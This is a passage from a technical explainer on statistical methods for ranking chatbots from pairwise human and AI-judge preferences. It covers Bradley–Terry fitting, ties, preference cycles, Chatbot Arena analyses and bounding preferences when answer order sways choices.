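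The remedy is to weight each answer by one over the probability of picking its pair. In Sargent and colleagues' experiment, intervals that should have contained the true difference 90% of the time did so only 40% of the time for the worst-affected pair without weighting, and 88% of the time with it. Weighting makes estimates less precise, because an answer about a rarely chosen pair can count more than 40 times as much as one about a pair from the top five. The method also has to keep picking every pair occasionally, because weighting can't make up for pairs that have no chance of being picked.

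Even with weighting, models that face only the first few prompts will look worse than they are if those prompts happen to be hard. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating each prompt's difficulty. Adaptive selection can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is, a warning Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute to the assessment researcher Tom Bramley. In their own simulations, choosing the most uncertain pair worked best at low and moderate noise, but another method gave better rankings when answers were very noisy.

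### Adding AI judgements to a small human sample

AI models can judge far more pairs than people can, but they may prefer different things. Prediction-powered ranking uses a small human sample to correct them. In its simplest form,

estimated human share = AI share on all prompts + (human share − AI share) on the prompts that both judged.

For example, an AI judge picks model A on 64% of 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, the judge picks A 62% of the time and people pick A 54% of the time. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 64% gives an estimate that people prefer A 56% of the time.

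The correction removes the judge's average bias, but the estimate becomes more precise only if the judge predicts individual answers well. People alone would give a margin of error of 4.4 points in this example. Multiplying the judge's answers by a weight between 0 and 1 keeps a poor judge from doing harm:

| Judge and respondent disagree on | Margin of error, full weight | Margin of error, best weight |
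|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts | 2.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 20% of prompts | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 40% of prompts | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |

Noisy respondents limit what AI judges can add. If respondents have an error rate of 20%, even a judge that always predicted their usual answer would disagree with them on 20% of prompts.

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, tested the approach on human votes from Chatbot Arena, reporting a range of possible ranks for each of 12 models. The ranges based on AI judges alone were often inconsistent with human preferences, and adding a small human sample made them more likely to contain the true ranks. Such ranges can be wide even on a large leaderboard. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to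 29th.

The method allows for an inaccurate or biased AI judge, but it assumes that the prompts people judged are a random sample of the same population as the rest, or that the developer knows the probability of selecting each one. If people judge only the hard cases, the correction will be wrong for the easy ones. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a judge's errors cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the ones an active method selects. The guarantees also hold only for large samples. Because the method treats human answers as the target, it will reproduce any order effect in them.

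Adding more AI judges may not help much because they often make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel can amount to only a few independent votes.

### A plan for comparing four models

Suppose a developer wants to rank four models by how much people like their replies to everyday requests. The four models form six pairs, and the developer wants to detect any pair in which 60% of people prefer one model.

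| Step | Calculation | Answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for a 20% error rate | The observed share is 56% | 545 |
| Allow for six tests | Each test uses a level of 5% / 6 | 841 |
| Allow for three answers per person on each pair | Multiply by 1 + 2 × 0.05 | 925 |
| Allow for 20% ties | Divide by 0.8 | 1,157 |

If each person compares each pair of models three times, this takes 386 people, who each make 18 comparisons on 18 different prompts. The developer draws 1,158 prompts at random from real requests and uses each prompt once for each pair of models, with a different respondent each time. The software shows each model first in half of its comparisons with each other model, and records the order.

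A week later, each person repeats two of their comparisons, one in the original order and one reversed. Two repeats are too few to estimate each person's error rate, but all 772 together can estimate the average to within about 3 percentage points. The repeats don't count towards the ranking. The total is 7,720 comparisons.

Before the main study, the developer runs a pilot with about 30 people to check its guesses about errors, ties and correlation. If the correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the study needs 491 people.

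An equal split between the pairs is simpler to analyse than an adaptive one and loses little precision with only four models. It also gives every pair enough direct answers to be estimated without data from the other pairs. If a single scale fits all four models and the models are close, indirect comparisons through the other two will roughly double the information about each pair.

The developer could also have an AI judge compare the models on these prompts and on 10,000 more from the same source, then use the human answers to correct the judge's results. If 386 people are too expensive, the developer could use a quarter as many, but would then reliably detect only preferences of about 70% or more and should report any closer pair as unresolved, not as a tie.

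## Fitting a utility scale to inconsistent choices

Suppose respondents compare each pair of three replies, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 75 times. Each pair's log-odds give utility differences of 0.85, 0.41 and 1.10, respectively. These are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that A leads C by about 1.25.

Maximum likelihood resolves the conflict by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. With C's utility fixed at zero, the likelihood is

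L = p(AB)⁷⁰ (1 − p(AB))³⁰ × p(BC)⁶⁰ (1 − p(BC))⁴⁰ × p(AC)⁷⁵ (1 − p(AC))²⁵,

where each p is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first reply in the pair wins.

Software finds the best values by adjusting them repeatedly until each reply's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 145 for A, 90 for B and 65 for C. The best values here are uA = 1.16 and uB = 0.36.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
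|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 68.9% |
| B over C | 60% | 58.9% |
| A over C | 75% | 76.1% |

Each fitted share differs from the observed share by 1.1 points. If the model were exactly right, chance would produce a larger difference about two times in three, so these data give no reason to doubt the model.

### How uncertain the scale is

The standard error of an estimate depends on how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. For these data, the 95% confidence intervals are:

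| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.45 to 1.14 |
| B − C | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.70 |
| A − C | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.80 to 1.52 |

The direct comparisons of B and C alone would give a standard error of 0.20. Adding the comparisons with A reduces it to 0.17, but only if a single scale fits all three replies.

These intervals also assume 300 independent answers. If 30 people gave 10 answers each, the developer should resample whole respondents. The software draws 30 people at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each person's answers. It then refits the scale, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. If answers from the same person are similar enough to give a design effect of 1.45, the interval for B − C widens to about −0.04 to 0.77,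 and B's lead over C is no longer clear.

The unit to resample depends on what the developer wants to generalize about. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how votes between related chatbots differ from other votes, so it resamples whole families of chatbots. This gave wider intervals than resampling voters.

A narrow interval doesn't guarantee that a ranking is robust. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) proposes looking for a small set of votes, such as 1% of the total, whose removal would change the order.

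### Options that never lose

If A had won all 200 of its comparisons, its estimated utility would be infinite, just as there was no finite estimate for the respondent who always picked the warm reply. The same happens to a group of options that never loses to anything outside the group. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result showing that a finite estimate exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other.

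A penalty on large utilities always gives a finite answer. The usual version maximizes

ln L − (u₁² + u₂² + …) / (2s²),

which is equivalent to assuming in advance that utilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. But when one option never loses, the size of the estimate then comes largely from the penalty. For that respondent's 10 picks out of 10, suppose the developer puts the penalty on the difference between the two replies:

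| Assumed standard deviation s | Estimated difference | Implied share for the warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

Another common fix is to add half a win to each side. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) does this when calculating log-odds. With ten wins and no losses, the estimated difference is ln(10.5 / 0.5), or 3.0. The data alone support only a lower limit on the difference. If the warm reply's true share were below 74%, ten wins in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the difference is probably at least 1.05. A developer who reports a single number should also report the penalty.

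### What depends on the curve

Refitting the three replies with the normal curve changes almost nothing. The fitted shares become 68.8%, 58.8% and 76.2%, and B is still 31% of the way from C to A.

The choice of curve matters more for lopsided pairs. A 99% win rate implies a utility gap 5.4 times that of a 70% win rate under the logistic curve, but 4.4 times under the normal curve. The two curves can also give different predictions, which matters to a developer worried about rare failures. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A 1.2% of the time under the logistic curve and 0.5% under the normal curve.

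The curve can even decide a ranking when two options have never met. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and D beats C 85% of the time. To compare A with D, the model has to weigh two modest wins against one large one:

| Curve | A's lead over C | D's lead over C | Higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.69 | 1.73 | D |
| Normal | 1.05 | 1.04 | A |

More answers on the same three pairs wouldn't settle this, but comparing A with D directly would.

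| Statement | Does it survive a change of curve? |
|---|---|
| People choose A over B more often than not | Yes |
| The gap behind a 70% win is larger than the gap behind a 60% win | Yes, if both pairs have the same noise |
| A ranks above D, although nobody compared them | Not always |
| One gap is 5.4 times another | No |
| C would beat A in 1.2% of comparisons | No |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several replies, but not for training that weighs average reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, because stretching the top of the scale preserves the order but changes which risks are worth taking.

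### Testing whether one scale fits

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires A's share against C to be at least as large as both of the other shares. Any model with one utility per option and one increasing link function implies the strong version. Bradley–Terry also requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C.

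With A beating B 70 times and B beating C 60 times, the result for A against C could pass some of these tests and fail others:

| A's wins over C, out of 100 | Weak | Strong | Gap in the log-odds | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Holds | Holds | 0.15 | 68% |
| 65 | Holds | Fails | 0.63 | 8% |
| 45 | Fails | Fails | 1.45 | Under 0.1% |

In the middle row, the 65% share is lower than 70%, but ordinary sampling error could explain the difference. Developers therefore shouldn't reject a model just because the observed shares break a rule.

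The last row is a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The software will still fit a scale, but the result is misleading:

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58% |
| B over C | 60% | 48% |
| A over C | 45% | 57% |

The fitted scale puts C above B, although people chose B over C 60% of the time. When every pair is compared the same number of times, Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins, and C has 95 wins to B's 90.

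With many options, some cycles will appear by chance. If three replies are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of votes, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. A leaderboard of 129 models has about 350,000 groups of three, so the worst cycle among them is weak evidence that preferences are really cyclic, and testing all the cycles together is better.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to split a set of pairwise results into a part that a single scale can represent and a part made up of cycles. Xing applied this to votes from Chatbot Arena, dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then fitted a Bradley–Terry scale, simulated votes from it 2,000 times and split each simulated set the same way to see how much cyclic variation chance would produce. Cycles made up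 4.2% of the variation in the real log-odds and 2.5% on average in the simulations (p = 0.008).

A single scale therefore doesn't fit these votes exactly, but the error is small, and no individual cycle stood out. The evidence of misfit also weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side.

To check whether the misfit matters for prediction, the developer can remove all the votes on some pairs, fit the scale to the rest, and predict the missing results. In the original example, leaving out the comparison of A with C gives a prediction of 78%, and the observed figure is 75%. Removing random votes from every pair is a weaker test, because the model is still fitted to some votes on each pair.

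Bakshi and colleagues ran both tests on Arena votes. Models flexible enough to represent cycles reduced prediction error by at most about 0.02% overall and did worse than Bradley–Terry on held-out pairs. The votes may contain real cycles, but fitting them hasn't helped predict new votes.

### Where cycles come from

If a cycle is too large to be noise, people may be using different criteria for different pairs. A respondent might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its length, and C to A for its practical advice. Each choice makes sense, but assigning each reply a single utility cannot reproduce all three.

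A cycle can also appear when everyone has a consistent ranking. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox, in which three groups of equal size rank the options differently:

| Ranking of each third | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Cycles can arise even more easily if different people answer different pairs. Suppose A is the warmest reply and C the bluntest. If people who like warmth judge A against B and B against C, while people who like bluntness judge A against C, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Randomly assigning pairs to respondents prevents this, though the Condorcet paradox can still occur.

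A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. In any mixture of consistent rankings, the shares for these three preferences therefore add up to at most 200%, and a higher total would rule out such a mixture. In the cyclic example they add up to 70 + 60 + 55 = 185%, so a mixture could explain it. The same limit applies to one person who draws a different ranking each time, a possibility that *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests in AI models.

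To find the cause of the cycle, the developer can ask the same people to judge all three pairs several times. If most individuals keep producing the same cycle, they are probably using several criteria. If each person ranks the replies consistently but their rankings differ, the cycle comes from combining those rankings.

### Models for ties

The basic model has no place for ties. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people call a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, η. With d as the utility difference uA − uB,

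P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − η)) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + η)),

and the rest are ties. The Davidson model instead makes the three probabilities proportional to

e^(d/2) for A, e^(−d/2) for B, and ν for a tie,

where a larger ν means more ties. In both models, ties become less common as the utility difference grows.

Take the earlier example in which 40 people chose the warm reply, 20 chose the blunt one and 40 called a tie:

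| Treatment of ties | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each reply | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper (η = 0.90) | 0.49 |
| Davidson (ν = 1.41) | 0.69 |
| Drop ties | 0.69 |

The warm reply comes out ahead under all four treatments of ties, but a developer comparing the sizes of differences across studies needs to know which treatment each study used. For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same estimate as dropping ties. With several pairs, it also uses the ties, since frequent ties suggest that two options are close.

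A single tie parameter for all chatbots may not be enough. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons and found errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between chatbots reduced those errors about a hundredfold. The top chatbots' ranks were stable across versions of the model, but lower ranks changed more.

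### Models for differences between respondents

Three other extensions allow for people who differ in consistency, attention or taste. In these formulas, F is the link function and r stands for a respondent:

| Extension | Probability of choosing A | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent-specific noise | F(kᵣ(uA − uB)) | Some people answer the same pairs much more consistently than others |
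| Careless answers | α/2 + (1 − α)F(uA − uB) | Even a reply that is obviously better sometimes loses |
| Hierarchical model | F(uA,ᵣ − uB,ᵣ), with each person's utilities drawn from a distribution around the group's | Tastes differ, but each person gives few answers |

In the first model, a larger kᵣ means less noise, and kᵣ can differ greatly between people. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For the same one-step difference in accuracy, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%, according to the fitted curve. People comparing chatbot replies may vary more or less, since judging angles tests perception and has a right answer.

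The second model, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses for choices made by AI models, assumes that a fraction α of answers are coin tosses. With α at 10%, no reply can win more than 95% of the time. A reply that would otherwise win 70% of the time wins 68%, which barely changes the estimated utility difference. A reply that would otherwise win 99% of the time wins 94%, which lowers the estimated difference from 4.6 to 2.8. A developer who ignores these random answers will therefore underestimate large differences most.

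The hierarchical model estimates each person's utilities from their own answers and the group's. Suppose the average utility difference between the warm and blunt replies is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. Someone who picks the warm reply 5 times out of 10 gets an estimate of about 0.52, because ten answers are weak evidence about one person. Someone who picks it 50 times out of 100 gets about 0.12. The model does not determine how to average different people's utilities.

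### Careless people and close pairs

Adding one noise parameter, k, for everyone doesn't measure carelessness, because the model contains only the product k(uA − uB). Extra noise therefore looks the same as a weaker preference, as it did for the tired respondent. A 60% share could come from careful people (k = 1) who see a difference of 0.41, or from careless people (k = 0.2) who would see a difference of 2.03 if they paid attention. Repeating the comparison doesn't distinguish the two groups, because both would match their first answer 52% of the time.

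This can change a ranking when careless and careful people judge different pairs. Suppose A beats B 55 times out of 100, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C 90 times. A beats each of the others more often than not, but B has the most wins overall (135, against 115 for A and 50 for C), so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. We would see the same results if A were well ahead of B, B were equally far ahead of C, and the people who judged A's pairs were about a tenth as consistent as those who compared B with C. Xing gives a similar example and warns that a near-even split between two replies may mean that respondents missed an important difference.

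If one person splits 60/40 on pairs where others split 95/5, that person either makes more mistakes or cares less about the difference. Pairs with a known right answer can distinguish these two explanations, at least when the mistakes come from inattention. Response times may also help, since they carry information that the choice alone lacks about the size of a difference.

### Does Bradley–Terry fit votes on chatbots?

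In the most detailed recent test, the Bradley–Terry model appeared to work well for unrelated chatbots and less well for closely related ones. Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair, they compared the direct result with the one implied by both chatbots' results against shared opponents. Among unrelated chatbots, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts.

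Votes between related models were more decisive than that. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The researchers estimated how much to multiply the utility difference for each kind of pair, with unrelated pairs set at 1:

| Pair | 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
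| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, so the individual estimates are uncertain, but together they also depart from Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004). Counting ties as half wins reduces the first figure in the table from 1.37 to 1.19.

A likely explanation is that similar models share strengths and weaknesses, so people's impressions of them rise and fall together. The shared part cancels out in a direct comparison, which leaves less noise. In Thurstone's model, if impressions of unrelated options are independent and impressions of two related ones have a correlation of ρ, the multiplier is 1/√(1 − ρ). A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. But the votes could show the same pattern if voters disagree about qualities that related models have in common, and Arena data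 isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The leaderboard hardly changes when the model allows for this. No pair of siblings swapped places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions gave an estimate with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and more votes would keep reducing the error. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many the developer collected, so direct comparison becomes more accurate at roughly 400 votes.

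Reward models may have a similar problem, since developers often train them on comparisons between two replies from the same language model. In a dataset of human choices between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone. Arena scores average over many prompts, while a reward model scores replies to one prompt at a time, so the leaderboard result may not apply to reward models.

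## Bounding preferences when choices change with the frame

Suppose 1,000 respondents each compare the warm and blunt replies once, and the software shows the warm reply first to a random half of them. Respondents choose the warm reply 62% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. A position term would turn these shares into a utility difference, but only by assuming that order affects everyone equally. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much a researcher can learn without that assumption. Their method needs two options, two frames and only one choice per person.

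### Four assumptions

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The frame doesn't change what people prefer | The frame carries information, as a "Sponsored" label does |
| Chance decides who sees which frame | The software shows the stronger model's reply first more often |
| People who would choose the same reply in both orders prefer that reply | They make the same mistake in both orders, such as trusting a fluent wrong answer |
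| Frame monotonicity: coming first never makes anyone reject a reply they would otherwise choose | Some people favour whichever reply they read last |

A developer can ensure that the second assumption holds by randomizing, and can usually tell whether the first holds by considering what people learn from the frame. The other two assumptions are about how people behave.

The third assumption is weaker than the usual assumption that everybody prefers what they choose. The order effect rules out the usual assumption, because some people would have chosen differently if the replies had swapped places. Goldin and Reck drop it for those people and keep it for everyone else.

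### From two shares to a range

Under frame monotonicity, nobody chooses a reply because it comes second. The 48% who chose the warm reply when it came second would also have chosen it if it had come first, so they are consistent and prefer it. By the same reasoning, the 38% who chose the blunt reply when the warm one came first are consistent and prefer the blunt one. Since the two groups of respondents differ only by chance, both percentages apply to everyone. The remaining 14% choose whichever reply comes first.

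If s₁ is the share choosing the warm reply when it comes first and s₂ the share when it comes second, then

consistent share = s₂ + (1 − s₁) = 0.48 + 0.38 = 0.86,

and the share of consistent respondents who prefer the warm reply is

s₂ / (s₂ + 1 − s₁) = 0.48 / 0.86 = 56%.

The choices don't reveal what the other 14% prefer. If none of them prefer the warm reply, 48% of the whole population prefers it, and if all of them do, 62% does. This is called partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions confine the answer to a range. Here the range includes 50%, so the developer can't tell which reply most people prefer.

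Surveying more people wouldn't narrow the range of 48% to 62%. It would only reduce the margin of error on each figure, which is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people and would be almost zero with a million.

The range can still guide a decision. If the developer has to pick one reply for everyone, the warm one would disappoint at most 52% of people, while the blunt one could disappoint as many as 62%.

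Averaging the two orders gives 55%, but this figure still includes the 14% who follow the order. Goldin and Reck (2019) warn in *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects* that pooling the frames generally doesn't estimate anything useful. The difference is small here, but if the warm reply won 80% of the time when first and 40% when second, the average would be 60%, compared with 67% among consistent respondents. A developer who required a two-thirds majority would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

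A study may also vary several frames at once, such as the order and a "Recommended" badge. In their *Online Appendix*, Goldin and Reck (2018) compare the two extremes. In one, the warm reply comes first and has the badge, and in the other, the blunt reply has both advantages. Only people who would choose the same reply under every combination count as consistent, so the range for the population usually widens.

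### When some people defy the frame

Some respondents might choose whichever reply comes second. Goldin and Reck call people who go against the frame frame-defiers. They look like consistent respondents because the method treats every choice of the second reply as a sign of a real preference. Half of them see the warm reply second and half see the blunt one second, so they add equally to the apparent support for each reply.

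The same two shares, 62% and 48%, fit many different populations:

| Defy the frame | Follow the frame | Consistently warm | Consistently blunt | Warm share among consistent people | Possible share of everyone preferring warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 48% | 38% | 56% | 48–62% |
| 10% | 24% | 38% | 28% | 58% | 38–72% |
| 20% | 34% | 28% | 18% | 61% | 28–82% |
| 38% | 52% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10–100% |

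The last row has the largest possible share of frame-defiers, which is 38% because only 38% of people chose the blunt reply when it came second. In that case, only 10% of people are consistent, and all of them prefer the warm reply. The other 90% could prefer either reply. Without frame monotonicity, the developer therefore knows only that between 10% and 100% of people prefer the warm reply.

The result for consistent respondents is more robust. Frame-defiers pull the estimate towards one half, so when the estimate is above one half, the true share is at least as high. The developer can still conclude that at least 56% of consistent respondents prefer the warm reply, though consistent respondents may make up far less than 86% of the total.

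Without monotonicity, a reply can win in both orders and still lack majority support. If the warm reply won 60% of the time when shown first and 55% when shown second, as few as 15% of people might prefer it. That would require 40% of people to choose whichever reply came second, which seems unlikely, but the two shares don't rule it out.

Monotonicity is easier to defend for some frames than for others. When a form has an option already ticked, inattentive people will leave it ticked, and it is hard to see why many would untick it just because it was ticked. Monotonicity is harder to defend for the order of replies, because a respondent who stops reading early will favour the first reply, while one who forgets the first reply may favour the second.

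The developer can test monotonicity by checking whether coming first lowers a reply's share in any subgroup, such as people using phones. If it does, monotonicity is false. Monotonicity can fail even if no such subgroup turns up, because followers can outnumber defiers in every subgroup.

Showing each person both orders is a better check. In the earlier counterbalanced example, 5 of the 100 people went against the order. The method would estimate from the 75% and 55% shares alone that 69% of consistent people preferred warmth, but the actual figure was 50 out of 70, or 71%.

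### What response noise does to the estimate

The method treats each person's choice in each order as fixed, but respondents make mistakes. Someone who guesses will choose against the frame half the time, and the method will count each of those choices as a consistent preference. If everyone guessed, each reply would win 50% of the time in both orders, and the formula would classify all respondents as consistent and evenly split.

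Suppose everyone has a usual answer in each order and departs from it with error rate e. The share who would usually choose the warm reply is then

(observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

With an error rate of 10%, the observed 62% and 48% become 65% and 47.5%. Putting the corrected shares into Goldin and Reck's formulas gives:

| Error rate | Corrected shares (first, second) | Consistent | Warm share among consistent people | Range for everyone |
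|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62%, 48% | 86% | 56% | 48–62% |
| 10% | 65%, 47.5% | 82.5% | 58% | 47.5–65% |
| 20% | 70%, 47% | 77% | 61% | 47–70% |
| 30% | 80%, 45% | 65% | 69% | 45–80% |

A developer who ignores noise will therefore overestimate how many people are consistent, underestimate how one-sided their preferences are, and report too narrow a range for the population.

The correction depends on who makes the mistakes. The observed shares would be the same if 20% of people guessed every time and the rest never erred. If the guessers have preferences but were too careless to express them, the range for everyone is 38–72% instead of 47.5–65%.

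Repeats in the original order give the error rate, and comparing them with repeats in the reversed order shows how many people are sensitive to order. If everyone has the same error rate and nobody remembers their first answer, then

share sensitive to order = (same-order agreement − reversed-order agreement) / (2 × same-order agreement − 1).

With an error rate of 10%, people choose the same reply 82% of the time when they see the replies again in the original order. If nobody defies the frame, they should choose the same reply about 71% of the time when the order is reversed, because 17.5% of people follow the order.

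Suppose the developer finds only 65%. The formula then implies that about 27% of people are sensitive to order. Since the corrected shares differ by only 17.5 points, about 22% must follow the frame and about 5% must defy it. The developer can therefore use repeats to test monotonicity as well as to measure noise, but this takes a large sample. With 500 repeats of each kind, the estimate of 27% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a small share of people who defy the frame would be hard to detect.

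### Estimating what inconsistent people prefer

The developer has to assume something about people whose choices depend on the frame to replace the range with a single number. Goldin and Reck show how much this assumption matters, using records of 9,887 employees at a large American firm. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan, and 49% did. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 86% took part. Among the 63% whose choice didn't depend on the default, an estimated 78% preferred to be in the plan.

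| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35–100% |
| All four | 49–86% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enrol as the others | 49–78% |
| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they are consistent | 75% |
| All four, and employees accept the default when too little is at stake for them | 69% |

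The fourth row extrapolates through observed traits. In a made-up version for the two replies, half the respondents are experienced chatbot users and half are new:

| Group | Warm first | Warm second | Consistent | Warm share among consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 68% | 64% | 96% | 67% |
| New | 56% | 32% | 76% | 42% |
| Everyone | 62% | 48% | 86% | 56% |

Most people whose choices depend on the order are new users, who tend to prefer bluntness. If inconsistent people have the same preferences as consistent people in their own group, 46% of the inconsistent people prefer the warm reply. The estimate for the whole population is then 54%, the average of 67% and 42%.

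This fails if people who follow the order differ from others in the same group. For example, new users who want bluntness might care a lot about it, while those who want warmth care only slightly and choose whatever comes first. The inconsistent new users would then mostly prefer warmth, and the estimate of 54% would be too low. Such an error could be large. From the same pension data, matching on traits gave an estimate that 71% of inconsistent employees wanted to enrol, while the model based on stakes gave 56%.

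Chatbot developers may also lack useful traits to match on, since demographic traits barely predicted Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency.

A second approach is to change how easily the frame sways people. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing what people prefer a decision-quality instrument. They suggest time pressure, or asking people to memorize a 10-digit number before choosing. Suppose the original respondents had 10 seconds to answer, while another randomly chosen group had no limit:

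| | Warm first | Warm second | Consistent | Consistent and prefer warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 62% | 48% | 86% | 48% |
| No limit | 57% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| Difference | | | 7 points | 2 points |

The extra time made another 7% of people consistent, and about 29% of them (2 of the 7 percentage points) prefer the warm reply. If the same is true of the 7% who still follow the order, 52% of the whole population prefers it.

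The 29% is very imprecise because it is the ratio of two small differences. With 500 people in each of the four conditions, its margin of error is 68 percentage points. The unhurried group's answers are more useful on their own, since they narrow the range for the population to 50–57% without any assumption about the people who remain inconsistent. A developer who can give everyone enough time should usually do so.

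Time pressure also fails as an instrument if it changes what people want. A hurried reader may prefer the blunt reply because it is shorter. Researchers can check for this by applying the same time limit to pairs where order has no effect. If choices still change, the limit affects more than people's sensitivity to order. Hurried people may also guess more, and the method would wrongly count their guesses as consistent choices.

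### Other ways to treat conflicting choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where a person's choices conflict, they leave the options unranked rather than guess which one the person prefers. For the 100 people who saw both orders, their rule would rank the warm reply as better for 50 and the blunt one as better for 20, and leave the two replies unranked for the other 30.

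This fits the view that people whose choices change with the order have no preference to discover. Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as a guide to welfare in their own right, not as evidence of an underlying preference. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent people's preferences don't count can stop at the 56%.

However, the rule is hard to apply to noisy comparisons, because it requires several choices from each person and a single slip is enough to remove a ranking. Someone who always prefers the warmer reply but makes errors 10% of the time would choose it in all of ten comparisons only 35% of the time. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, which might include answers given too quickly for the person to have read both replies. But discarding every answer that looks like a mistake would require already knowing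 what the person prefers.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, instead start with a model of how circumstances distort choices, then look for preferences that could have produced the data. One of their models is satisficing, in which people consider options in order and take the first that is good enough. If none is good enough, they choose the best one.

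Under this model, someone who chooses the second reply must prefer it, because the first wasn't good enough, but someone who chooses the first may simply have stopped there. Goldin and Reck apply the same logic to choices against the frame. The data can also reveal some violations of the model, since nobody who follows it would choose the second reply in both orders.

The inference fails if we change the model slightly, so that people who find neither reply good enough choose the last one they read. They would choose whichever reply came second in both orders, and neither choice would show what they prefer. Asking respondents to mark replies that are not good enough could help to tell the two versions of the model apart.

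A model of how people make mistakes can even reverse a preference inferred from choices that never conflict. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would favour b over a, because b is higher both times. But if anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking also reverses everything between them, the true ranking must be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c. In the first case, the person made one small mistake on the first occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the second. Either way, a is better than b. This conclusion depends on the assumption about mistakes, which would be hard to justify for chatbot replies.

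### Testing whether a frame adds value

In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) test a family of models using only the overall share of choices each option receives. They assume that people choose the option they value most, and that a frame such as a "Recommended" badge can raise an option's value to a person but never lower it. The size of the boost can differ between people and options.

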